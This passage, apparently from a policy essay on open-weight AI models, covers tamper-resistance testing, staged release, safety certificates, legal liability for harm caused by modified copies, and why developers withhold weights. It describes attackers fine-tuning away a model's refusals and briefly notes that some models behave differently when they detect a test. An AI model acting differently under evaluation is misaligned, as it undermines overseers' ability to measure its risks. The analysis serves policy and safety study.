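|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 116.8 billion parameters | 6.9 billion | 5 billion |
| The attacker's resources | Computing budget in the millions of dollars | About 300 million tokens | About 0.5 million tokens |
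| What the tests measured | Biology questions, laboratory troubleshooting and hacking challenges | Biology questions | Prediction of text on each subject |
| Main gap | Better data and software than OpenAI used | Fine-tuning combined with supplied documents | Larger attacks, and models trained as assistants |

Casper and colleagues list testing a model's resistance to later tampering among 16 open technical problems. Evaluators measure the size of an attack in tokens, training steps, computing or effort, and no standard method converts one into another. Two attacks of the same size can also have very different results depending on the training data used. A regulator that required resistance to 10,000 steps would therefore not know how much protection that provided.

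Most tests cover only fine-tuning. People can also merge models, compress them or alter them in other ways, and researchers have rarely tested defences against these changes. Testing every combination would cost too much, and nobody yet knows which attacks are similar enough for one test to stand in for several. Evaluators also can't reliably predict whether a model will infer dangerous information from harmless training data. If it can, a developer's list of documents removed from the training data is weaker evidence that the model lacks dangerous knowledge.

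Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models. Z.AI has a commercial interest in publishing weights, yet the framework is fairly strict. Tse and colleagues advise developers to judge a model by the most that a well-resourced person could get out of its weights, and to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. They also advise developers to report wider uncertainty about the remaining risk, because tests of safeguards can make a weak safeguard look durable. Testing is harder still because some recent models behave differently when they detect a test.

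The framework divides potential attackers into four groups, from ordinary users to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. One skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else, so certifying the model as safe against ordinary users alone is not enough. A test should assume the resources of the most capable attacker likely to modify the model and share it, even if few people have those resources.

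### Releasing a model in stages

A developer unsure of its test results can open access gradually. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners examined the model in controlled settings before wider hosted access began, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from the company and describes the order of events but not what the testers found.

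Staged release is useful because the developer can still fix or withdraw the model during the early stages. Outside specialists may find uses that the developer's staff did not think of. If the developer also lets customers fine-tune the model on its servers, it can see what they try to make the model do, which gives a better idea of what people will do with it after publication. Defenders also gain time, for example to repair software flaws that the model is good at finding.

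The early stages of a staged release cannot reproduce the conditions of the last, when anyone can download the weights. People who use a hosted model know that the company may be watching, and an attacker who expects the weights in three months has a good reason to wait. A trial period with little sign of misuse is therefore weak evidence about deliberate misuse after publication. Limiting the download to approved users lets the company keep some control for longer, but only until one of them shares the file.

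Developers could also publish most of a model and keep the rest on their own servers. Casper and colleagues doubt that this is ready for use. In experiments on small models, attackers could easily reconstruct small hidden parts, and the constant exchange with the server slows the model down. Publishing a model in encrypted form is even less practical, since current methods work only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

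### What a certificate could honestly claim

The developer of an open-weight model can certify that particular people, with stated resources, tried and failed to give the model particular dangerous abilities, but it cannot honestly certify that the model will remain safe whatever people do to it.

For gpt-oss, such a certificate might have covered biology and cybersecurity as of August 2025. It would have recorded that OpenAI's researchers, using the company's own training methods, basic tools and the data they could gather, produced a model that was on average no better than o3 on the listed tests. It would have stated that METR reviewed the method but not the decision. OpenAI would also have had to disclose the scores at which it would have withheld the model, which it has kept private. The certificate would not have covered what a pharmaceutical company could do with the model and its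 unpublished experiments, or what anyone could do with the software of 2027.

A claim like this would not have met a legal standard that required a developer to rule out hazardous capabilities after any modification by experts. The claim would still be good evidence that the developer had taken reasonable care, and another laboratory could check it by repeating the tests.

The claim would become less useful over time even though the weights stayed the same. Many of gpt-oss's failures in the hacking tests came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, misuse of tools and giving up on promising approaches too early. Better software around the model might correct some of these without changing the weights. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. That is a serious obstacle while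 attempts are expensive or likely to attract attention, but it shrinks as computing gets cheaper, especially for someone privately searching publicly available code for flaws.

A certificate should therefore carry a date and list the events that would call for a new test. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again after any material change in the training data, the model's tools or the way the developer releases it. For a published model, the list should also include changes the developer did not make, such as a much better fine-tuning method or a newly published collection of hazardous data. Developers should also review several past releases together, because a series of small increases in capability can add up to a dangerous one.

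A developer cannot recall the model if a new test goes badly, so it has to allow for better tools when it first decides whether to publish. It could test with a larger budget than it expects attackers to have, and decline to publish a model that only just passes. The size of that margin is still guesswork, because nobody has followed an open-weight model for several years to see how far outsiders can push it beyond its developer's worst case.

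## Who is liable when a modified copy causes harm?

Under current US law, a person who deliberately misuses a modified model is liable for the harm, but a victim would struggle to win a lawsuit against the laboratory that published the original weights. No court appears to have ruled on such a case yet, so lawyers have to reason from older disputes about other products.

Suppose laboratory A publishes a model's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. B, a hobbyist, trains the model to stop refusing harmful requests and uploads the result. C downloads B's version and uses it to break into a hospital's computers and shut them down. A patient suffers a serious injury because treatment comes too late, and the hospital loses $5 million on repairs and cancelled operations.

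C acted deliberately, so the legal case against C is simple. But C may be anonymous, abroad or penniless. B may be easier to find but is unlikely to have $5 million. The victims' lawyers will therefore focus mainly on A, which has the most money, even though its connection to the attack is the most distant.

### Negligence, step by step

To win in negligence, the patient must prove every element in the table.

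| Element | Laboratory A | Hobbyist B | Attacker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to take care | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Breach of that duty | Depends on A's tests and precautions | Likely, if B understood what the refusals prevented | Yes; the act was deliberate |
| Factual cause: no harm without this person's act | Disputed if C had other models to choose from | Doubtful if C could easily have removed the refusals | Yes |
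| Proximate cause: a close enough connection to the harm | The hardest element, because B and C both acted later | Hard, because C acted later | Yes |

People generally owe others reasonable care when their own actions create a risk of physical harm, but they have no general duty to control strangers. A would therefore argue that it only failed to control C, while the patient would argue that A released something dangerous. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* claims that developers are already liable under ordinary law if they fail to take reasonable care. That is broadly right about duty and breach, but it does not address causation, where A has its best defences.

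To decide whether A was careless, an American court may compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. If $2 million of extra testing would lower the chance of a $500 million disaster by one percentage point, it would prevent $5 million of expected harm, and skipping it would look careless. Withholding the weights is also a precaution, but the court would have to count everything honest users would lose. Nobody has measured that loss well, so a jury would largely have to guess.

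A's own tests could help either side. If A fine-tuned its model for hacking before release and found it no better than existing tools, A has good evidence that it took care. If the tests showed the model was better and A published anyway, the patient's lawyers will show the results to the jury. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) warns that this "paper trail" may lead developers to keep safety evaluations and operating logs secret. A developer could also avoid creating the evidence by not testing, but it would then struggle to argue that it had been careful.

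The patient must next show that C used B's version of A's model. If C ran it on a private machine, the only records may be on that machine. A can also argue that C would have used another company's model instead. A court might reject that argument, because every developer of a similar model could make it and the patient would then recover nothing from any of them. B could argue that removing the refusals made no difference. For hacking, that would be a good defence if the model resembled gpt-oss, which had not refused such tasks in OpenAI's tests.

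Proximate cause limits liability to harms closely enough connected to the careless act. A stranger's deliberate crime often breaks the connection, but usually not when the risk of that crime is what made the act careless. For example, a garage that leaves a customer's car unlocked overnight may have to pay when a thief takes it. The patient would therefore argue that C's attack was exactly what a careful laboratory would have worried about. OpenAI warned that attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss, which shows that a developer can readily foresee this kind of misuse.

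Nobel and colleagues think developers have a reasonable defence when a modified copy causes harm. A developer that has given up control can argue that it lacks proximate cause, or that nobody can build permanent safeguards into something designed for others to modify. Nobel and colleagues conclude that publishing the parts of a dangerous system may carry the least legal risk, even though it is the hardest kind of openness to reverse. Their account of the defence is convincing, but a court need not accept it. The developer chose to give up control, and if the careless act was the release itself, being unable to do anything afterwards does not excuse the developer.

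The hospital also faces the economic loss doctrine, under which American courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. Some of its $5 million loss might fall outside the rule if C destroyed its records, since lawyers can argue that data is itself property. The rule does not affect the patient's claim for physical injury.

### What "as is" protects

Nobel and colleagues note that almost all open-source licences disclaim warranties and liability. Apache 2.0, for example, offers the material "as is". If a company downloads A's model and loses money because the model makes mistakes, this wording gives A a strong defence.

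But the patient never downloaded the model or accepted the licence, and a contract generally cannot take away the rights of someone who is not a party to it. Disclaimers therefore protect a developer much better against claims from disappointed users than from injured strangers, and they help least in the disasters that safety laws are meant to prevent.

### Is a downloaded model a defective product?

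The patient might not have to prove carelessness under strict product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by their defective products however careful they were. In the United States, this law applies mainly to businesses that sell or distribute products, so it probably would not cover B, who gave the modified model away as a hobby.

American courts developed product liability rules for physical goods and have usually refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. Weights fall between the two, since they are a list of numbers that people run on a computer rather than read.

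In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed so far as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The judge did not decide whether the company was liable. Character Technologies ran the chatbot itself, and nobody had modified it or used it to attack someone else. The ruling would help the patient argue that software can be a product, but it does little to settle whether A is liable for what B and C did.

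Next, the patient must identify a defect. For a design claim, many US states require proof that the developer could reasonably have designed the product more safely. The patient could point to methods such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Filtering is a more plausible remedy for virology than for hacking, because knowledge that helps an attacker find a software flaw also helps a programmer fix it. The patient might also argue that A should have hosted the model instead of publishing it. A would answer that a hosted model is a different product, since its users cannot run it privately or alter it.

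B's changes give A another defence. Courts have faced a similar problem with factory machines whose owners removed the safety guards. Some have held that the manufacturer was not liable because the machine was safe when sold. Others have asked whether the manufacturer should have expected the removal and made it more difficult. Under the second approach, if anyone can remove a model's refusals in an afternoon, that weakness could count as a defect present at release.

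### Choi's argument against immunity

Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that releasing software for free, though admirable for its generosity and public benefit, does not remove a developer's duty to take due care. Some supporters of open models assume that giving software away should protect a developer from lawsuits. Choi compares this assumption with charitable immunity, an old doctrine that shielded charities such as hospitals from negligence claims and that most American states abandoned during the twentieth century.

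Choi is right on the narrow point. If a company carelessly publishes a dangerous model, the injured patient is no better off because the download was free. The comparison fits large companies especially well, because they often publish weights for commercial reasons.

But most of A's defences do not depend on immunity. Choi's argument lets the patient sue, but A can accept that it owed the patient due care and still argue that it met that duty, or that C's crime was too remote.

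The public benefits of openness may also matter when a court decides how much care a developer owed, and so could affect the verdict. Under the comparison above, a precaution that deprives thousands of researchers of a useful model is a greater burden than one that inconveniences a few. This doesn't restore immunity, because the developer would still have to take every precaution whose benefits outweighed its burden.

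Nobel and colleagues point out that broader liability could leave the field to large companies, because community projects usually lack the reserves or insurance to survive a lawsuit. When courts abolished charitable immunity, many reasoned that charities could now buy insurance. That reasoning applies less well to a volunteer who publishes a modified model and cannot get a policy. Legislators could protect such people with an exemption based on size or commercial activity, without exempting every developer that publishes weights.

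Constitutional law may also limit developers' liability. Nobel and colleagues discuss *Bernstein*, a series of rulings from the 1990s that treated source code as protected speech. If courts treated weights the same way, it would be harder to hold a developer liable just for publishing them. Scholars disagree about whether courts should, and a person can learn much less from reading weights than from reading source code.

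### What SB 1047 would have added

SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general sue a developer that broke its duties. It would not have given the patient a new right to sue, but victims could still have brought ordinary claims. In the hospital case, the attorney general could have sued only A, because B spent too little on fine-tuning to count as a developer and C only used the model.

The California Legislature's final text capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for any later violation at 30 percent. If that computing cost $150 million, the caps would have been $15 million and $45 million. The penalty clause applied to violations that caused death, bodily harm or property damage, as well as to imminent threats to public safety. Read literally, the clause could have applied to an injury to a single patient,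 provided A had broken one of its duties.

Those duties mostly concerned preventing critical harm, so the attorney general would have had to show that A was careless about mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million, even if the actual attack was smaller. A could also have relied on the exclusions from critical harm. For example, if C succeeded mainly because of ordinary hacking tools, A could have argued that its model had not materially contributed.

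Damages could have cost A far more than penalties. The bill let the attorney general seek compensation and punitive damages with no stated limit, as well as legal fees and court orders. The maximum first penalty of $15 million was only 3 percent of the $500 million in damage that the bill treated as catastrophic.

The bill also voided contract terms that waived a developer's liability or shifted it to users. A court could make a whole group of related companies pay if they had unreasonably organised themselves to avoid liability, for instance by putting a risky model in a subsidiary with no money.

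According to the sponsors' walkthrough, the bill would have been clearer than existing negligence law. The bill told courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it and how rigorously it investigated risks. But these factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer that did well on all of them could still have lost.

### The AI LEAD Act

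In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin (D-Illinois) and Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a federal product liability bill that would treat every AI system as a product. Its definitions set no minimum size and make no exception for free software, so they cover a student's small model as well as A's. Victims could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings or broken promises. They could also sue without proving carelessness if the product was unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a foreseeable way. Financial injury counts as harm, which would help the hospital.

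The bill excuses a developer from strict liability for harm "solely caused" by a substantial modification. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* omits "solely" when describing this exception, but the word matters a great deal for A. C's attack depended on abilities A had given the model, so B's changes were hardly the only cause.

A change also counts as a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorised it nor reasonably anticipated it. The Apache licence authorises modification, and A could reasonably have anticipated that someone would remove the refusals, so A would probably still face strict liability. B might be liable too, because the bill treats anyone who designs an AI system as a developer and defines design to include fine-tuning. C would be liable for deliberately misusing the model.

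Even so, the patient would have to prove that a defect in the model was a proximate cause of the injury. The bill doesn't specify when a criminal's actions break that causal link, so A would still have its best defence.

Companies that use open weights might end up paying more than those that publish them. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a "deployer" (someone who uses or operates the system) could be liable to the same extent as the developer. An American company that runs a Chinese laboratory's model could thus have to pay for the laboratory's mistakes. If the developer is solvent and already a party to the case, the deployer could usually ask the court to dismiss the claim against itself. Businesses would therefore have a good reason to choose models from companies that victims can sue.

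The bill also bans contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, which would probably make some open-source disclaimers unenforceable. According to National Law Review, it would set a four-year time limit for suing and apply to lawsuits filed after enactment even if the harm happened earlier. That would be particularly hard on developers that have already published weights, because they cannot withdraw them. In June 2026 the bill was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027.

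### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) goes further than current American law by treating software, including AI, as a product. The new rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, one day earlier than in the original text, following a correction reported in Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Weights that A published before then stay under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update could bring an older product under the new ones.

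Suppose the same attack happens in Munich in 2027, using a model that A published that year. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the Directive compensates only natural persons. The patient could therefore claim under it, but the hospital would have to rely on other German law.

A might first argue that weights are not a product. The Directive's recitals, reproduced by Lexaris, distinguish software from information and classify "the mere source code of software" as information. Weights are neither source code nor a complete program, but their purpose is to make a program work, so a court could reasonably treat them as software or a component of it.

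A's other defence is the exclusion for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a research model would probably qualify. A company that gives weights away to attract customers for its paid hosting might not, because free supply can still be commercial. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial, according to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024). The recitals describe open-source software as having openly shared source code, so a developer that publishes weights but keeps its training code secret may not qualify, even if it qualifies for the AI Act's exemption.

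The exclusion would normally cover B, the hobbyist, and C did not manufacture anything. If the exclusion also covered A, the patient would have no claim against any of them under the Directive, but could still bring ordinary negligence claims. The exclusion is compatible with Choi's view because it removes strict liability but not the duty to take care.

The position changes when a company builds the model into something it sells. If a German firm put a university's free model into a medical product, the firm, not the university, would be liable for defects in the model. According to Cyber Laws, an unofficial guide, the Directive also applies once a company integrates open-source software into a commercial product. This puts the cost on the business that profits from the product and can test it for a particular use.

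A company that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer. If B had been a business selling unrestricted models, the patient could have sued B on this basis. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) similarly assigns product liability for models without safeguards to those who deploy them, but concedes that liability does not address non-commercial misuse, which is what happened in the hospital attack.

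A is not liable for a defect that probably arose after release. The patient would reply that the model had its dangerous abilities from the start, and that its refusals were always easy to remove. Where no other product safety rule sets a threshold, the Directive does not treat a change to a product's performance or purpose as substantial if the manufacturer's initial risk assessment foresaw it. The Directive, like the AI LEAD Act, may therefore leave the original developer more exposed to liability when it predicted what people would do with the model. A careful developer has to make that prediction anyway, so A could not safely avoid this exposure by leaving the prediction out of its assessment.

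Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects that arise while the product is under their control, including missing security updates, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025). A can publish corrected weights but cannot install them on anyone's machine. The Directive's recitals excuse a manufacturer when the owner fails to install a safety update, but A would still be wise to publish one.

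### Proof and national differences

European claimants should find it easier to prove their case than under the old rules. Freeman and colleagues explain that a court may presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. In Germany, courts will be able to order the defendant to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the defendant refuses. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), they can also order disclosure from third parties such as suppliers and software companies, and appoint an expert to examine confidential training data. The patient might then obtain A's test results or a hosting site's download records. Neither would help much if C left no trace of which model the attack used.

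Developers may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This could help a laboratory whose model became dangerous only after somebody invented a better fine-tuning method. Germany and the Netherlands, among others, chose to keep this defence, but Finland's draft law did not include it, so the same weights could carry more legal risk in Finland than in Germany.

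The Directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting theirs, and Reed Smith found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany published its law on 27 October. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Until a country adopts its law, a victim there normally cannot rely on the Directive against a private company. National courts would apply existing law, interpreting it to fit the Directive as far as they can.

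### Uncertainty, large awards and insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* that liability may be the best tool for shaping AI developers' decisions. Its effectiveness depends partly on how much developers expect to pay. If a developer believes it has a 1 in 200 chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit, the expected cost is $5 million. A large company could afford this amount, which is about 3 percent of a $150 million training bill.

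But A's lawyers cannot calculate the chance of losing, because courts have not decided whether C's crime would break the chain of causation. If their estimates range from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20, the expected cost ranges from $500,000 to $50 million. This uncertainty probably deters a wealthy laboratory more than the expected award does. A can't remove the uncertainty by spending more on safety, because it doesn't know how much care a court would consider enough. Still, if Nobel and colleagues are right about the available defences, a confident company might conclude that publishing is legally safer than running the model itself.

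Raising an award from $100 million to $1 billion would not further deter a small developer worth $20 million. It would lose everything either way, and could not pay most of the victims. The cost of defending a lawsuit may worry it more, because even a successful defence could use up its money.

Insurance would normally help with both problems by replacing the risk of a rare, very large loss with a yearly premium and ensuring that victims receive some compensation. There is little good evidence on whether developers can buy it for open-weight models. A reader commenting on Interconnect, a technology newsletter, claims that the insurer W. R. Berkley excluded AI from its liability policies altogether, that AIG and Great American followed, and that the exclusions apply to both open and closed models. The reader doesn't quote the policies, so the claim still needs to be checked against them. In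 Germany, AssCompact's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a trade press article, warns that the new product liability law could leave gaps in businesses' existing insurance cover.

Insurers have reasons to be cautious about published weights in particular. They have almost no past claims on which to base a price, and one dangerous model could lead to claims in many countries at once. An insurer could require tests before release, but after an accident it could not limit its losses by making the developer withdraw the model.

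Germany's parliament has asked the government to consider compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of manufacturers from outside Europe. Under the new German law, these representatives can be liable for those manufacturers' products. According to A&O Shearman, parliament also wants the government to examine whether a privately funded compensation scheme is needed. The request isn't binding, but such insurance could help people harmed by a commercially supplied Chinese model, who might otherwise have to collect damages in China.

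## Have safety rules led developers to withhold weights?

So far there is little evidence that safety rules have led developers to withhold weights. Several companies with duties under the EU's AI Act published very large models in 2026, and companies that kept models closed mostly gave commercial or safety reasons. But this evidence consists of release dates and companies' own explanations, and none of it isolates the effect of law. It also wouldn't reveal whether a company had secretly shelved a model on its lawyers' advice.

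### The chilling argument

Ben Brooks, a former head of public policy at Stability AI, which publishes the weights of image generators, made the case that safety rules discourage open release in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). With a few unstated steps filled in, his argument runs as follows:

1. Safety rules give developers duties that depend on control over a model, which open-weight developers lack.
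2. The legal standard is uncertain, so developers cannot tell in advance whether they have met it.
3. The penalties are large.
4. Publishing weights earns little direct revenue.
5. Developers therefore withhold weights they would otherwise have published.

Brooks relies mainly on the claims about control and uncertainty. He argues that exempting cheap models merely creates a "regulatory cliff" near the frontier, where the most advanced models are, and that an open-weight developer beyond it could face liability with no clear way to comply.

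The claim about control is true of only some rules. California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act mostly require publication and reporting, which an open-weight developer can manage. Europe's requirement that safeguards withstand fine-tuning fits the claim much better, but "no clear path" was an overstatement even there, because the Code of Practice had come out several weeks before Brooks wrote. He also cites bills in Congress that would have required a licence to publish frontier weights. Such bills can worry a company that plans years ahead, though presumably the worry lessens each time one fails to pass.

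Legal uncertainty is the strongest part of the argument. Brooks complains that closed developers' practices have largely determined the emerging standards, and SB 1047 would have let courts compare a developer's safety protocol with those of its rivals, most of which are closed. But ordinary negligence law would leave developers uncertain even without AI laws, and a precise statute could reduce that uncertainty.

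Under the AI Act, Meta could be fined up to 3 percent of its revenue, or about $6 billion based on its 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. But a company that hosts its model without publishing the weights faces the same maximum, so the fine discourages publishing only to the extent that publishing makes a violation more likely. If publishing raised the chance of a maximum fine by one percentage point, the expected cost to Meta would be $60 million. Mistral, a much smaller French developer, faces a maximum fine of €15 million unless its turnover exceeds €500 million.

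The claim about revenue also supports a rival explanation, that companies withhold weights because closed models earn more. Suppose a company expects to gain $50 million by publishing a model, mostly from selling hosted access, and $40 million by keeping it closed. If the law added $15 million to the cost of publishing, the company would keep the model closed. But if keeping it closed were worth $400 million, the company would withhold the weights even without the legal cost. Brooks himself suspects that only firms with other lucrative businesses will give frontier models away, and perhaps only for a time.

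Even if the first four claims are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because withholding weights is only one possible response. A developer can also delay a release, publish a smaller model, remove hazardous training data, exclude a country or restrict the licence, all of which developers have done.

### Meta's changes of course

Meta's Llama licences are the clearest case of law keeping weights from anyone. In September 2024, Meta published Llama 3.2 under a licence that gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the image-reading versions. The Llama 4 licence had a similar exclusion in 2025. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation. Training cost and general safety worries cannot explain the difference, because Meta offered the same weights elsewhere.

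However, Meta was probably not worried about safety rules. Two months before Llama 3.2, it had published Llama 3.1 without excluding Europeans, although the largest version was well above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The image-reading Llama 3.2 models it withheld were much smaller. If Meta had feared the Act's safety duties, it would have withheld the larger model instead. A more likely reason is its dispute at the time over whether European data protection law let it train models on Europeans' posts and photos.

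According to AI Frontiers, by August 2025 Meta had delayed Llama Behemoth, its largest open model, and was citing "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes this as a clean break from the Llama family, which had a middling reception, and notes that Mark Zuckerberg was already promising new open models.

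Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, later gave a safety reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. He told Bloomberg that the model had triggered "high risk areas" early in training, particularly in biology, according to telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. He was describing Meta's own tests, not a legal duty. His explanation may be true but incomplete, because Meta had just rebuilt its AI programme and had an obvious commercial reason to keep the first result from competitors.

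Meta resumed open releases in August with Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Meta trained it by distillation from the closed Muse Spark, and suggests the company may have been trying to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. In an essay published that day, Zuckerberg complained that policy put American developers at a disadvantage against Chinese ones, including in access to training data. Like the Llama exclusion, his complaint points to rules about data.

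Zuckerberg also promised that an independent board would approve Meta's safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta voluntarily accepted a form of outside approval as it returned to publishing weights. It is unclear how strict the board will be, since Meta created the arrangement.

In October the company published Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, three days after announcing a more advanced closed model, Wonder, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* reports that Meta gave the open model extra safety training because others could modify it, and judged that it met the company's release criteria. If biological risk was the main obstacle in April, Meta may have found a way to reduce it.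 Meta may also have become willing to publish the model because it had a better one to sell.

As of September, Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of another model, Muse Spark 1.3. The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* treats the decision as partly about compliance, because the AI Act's open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. But Meta would have to provide the same documentation if it kept the weights closed, so not having the exemption is no reason to withhold them.

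### OpenAI, Mistral and Moonshot

TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model* reports that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss indefinitely in July 2025 because its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted more safety tests. OpenAI released the weights about three and a half weeks later, on 5 August. Brooks writes that OpenAI approved the release partly because the model was less advanced than its closed ones, including GPT-5, which it launched two days later.

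The release date is evidence against the view that European law drove the decision. If OpenAI had published gpt-oss-120b a few days earlier, before the AI Act's duties took effect, it would have had two more years to comply. OpenAI evidently did not think the extra time was worth hurrying for. It may have considered the duties light, since the model was probably below the systemic-risk threshold.

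Mistral is a better test because it is based in France. It offered hosted access to Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. It published them on 29 October, less than three months after the European Commission gained the power to fine developers. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company spent the intervening three weeks on training that raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence. Mistral says the release lets organisations own and control their AI, which is also its main argument for buying from a European company.

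How much the release proves depends on whether Large 4 counts as a model with systemic risk. Mistral does not specify this in its documents, according to *Mistral Large 4*, an Austrian report from news.at. The model uses about 52 billion parameters at a time, so it would pass the European threshold after training on roughly 32 trillion tokens. If Mistral used fewer tokens, the release shows only that the lighter duties for models below the threshold did not prevent it. The company concedes that the model could make real cyberattacks easier and says it adjusted the safeguards accordingly.

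Large 4's licence permits fine-tuning and commercial use, but anyone who wants to offer the model as a service to others needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral. The Commission interprets the open-source exemption as excluding models with a term like this. So either Large 4 has systemic risk and could not have used the exemption, or Mistral gave it up to charge hosting companies. In both cases, Mistral accepted the documentation duties and still published the weights.

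Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, follows a similar commercial pattern. It sold hosted access to Kimi K3 before publishing the weights on 27 July 2026. The licence requires a company that sells access to language models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group earns more than $20 million a year, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Publishing weights can therefore earn some direct revenue, as long as large hosts obey the licence.

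On 4 November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it had trained without cybersecurity data to limit misuse. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the released version solved 81 percent of the problems on a hard cyber test, against 90.5 percent for an unrestricted version. The reduction is modest, but it shows that a developer can remove some of a model's capability and still publish it.

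Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so training it on about 16 trillion tokens would take it past the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. It very likely passed that threshold, since DeepSeek-V3 was trained on almost that many tokens in 2024. Even so, the release of Kimi's weights is weak evidence that developers can tolerate strict duties, because its developer is in Beijing and may doubt that the Commission could make it pay a fine.

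### Law and its rivals

Different reasons for withholding weights should leave different patterns. The table compares what each would lead one to expect with what these companies did.

| Possible reason | Where withholding should be most common | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Safety law | Models above legal thresholds, once duties apply | Meta, Mistral and Moonshot published very large models after European enforcement began |
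| Data protection law | Europe, for models trained on personal data | Meta excluded the EU from its image-reading Llama models |
| Commercial advantage | A company's best model, in every country | Meta and OpenAI published weaker models than their best; Mistral and Moonshot published their flagships |
| Training cost | Expensive models from companies that depend on selling them | Mistral and Moonshot published, but required some hosts to seek a commercial agreement |
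| Developer's own safety judgement | Models that did badly in tests | Meta kept Muse Spark closed, on Wang's account; OpenAI delayed gpt-oss |

Commercial advantage is the main reason developers have withheld weights. In 2020, years before any of these laws, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 without publishing its weights, and it did not release an open language model again until gpt-oss. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, notes that American developers concentrate on closed systems to recover the cost of building them. Start-ups that publish weights are still developing a business case, according to Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*.

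Fear of distillation is harder to assess. The Manhattan Institute gives it as one reason the leading American labs keep even their older models closed. Having the weights makes distillation easier, because the copier needs no account and faces no limit on requests, but keeping them secret doesn't prevent it. US officials accuse Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, whose weights have never been published.

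Of the possible reasons for withholding weights, a developer's own safety judgement is the hardest to distinguish from a legal requirement. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a framework ruled out publishing the weights of a model with dangerous biological abilities, the developer would have both a safety reason and a legal duty to withhold them. An outsider could not tell whether the developer would have followed its framework without the law.

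Figures on open releases also do not show whether safety rules led developers to withhold weights. The Manhattan Institute reports that in almost every month of 2026 the largest Chinese open-weight release had more parameters than the largest American one. Among models above 20 billion parameters, 81 percent of Chinese releases had an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29 percent of American ones. Safety law is a weak explanation for these differences. American law consisted mainly of SB 53's publication and reporting duties, and Chinese companies that offer models to Europeans have the same European duties as American ones.

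### The July 2026 letter

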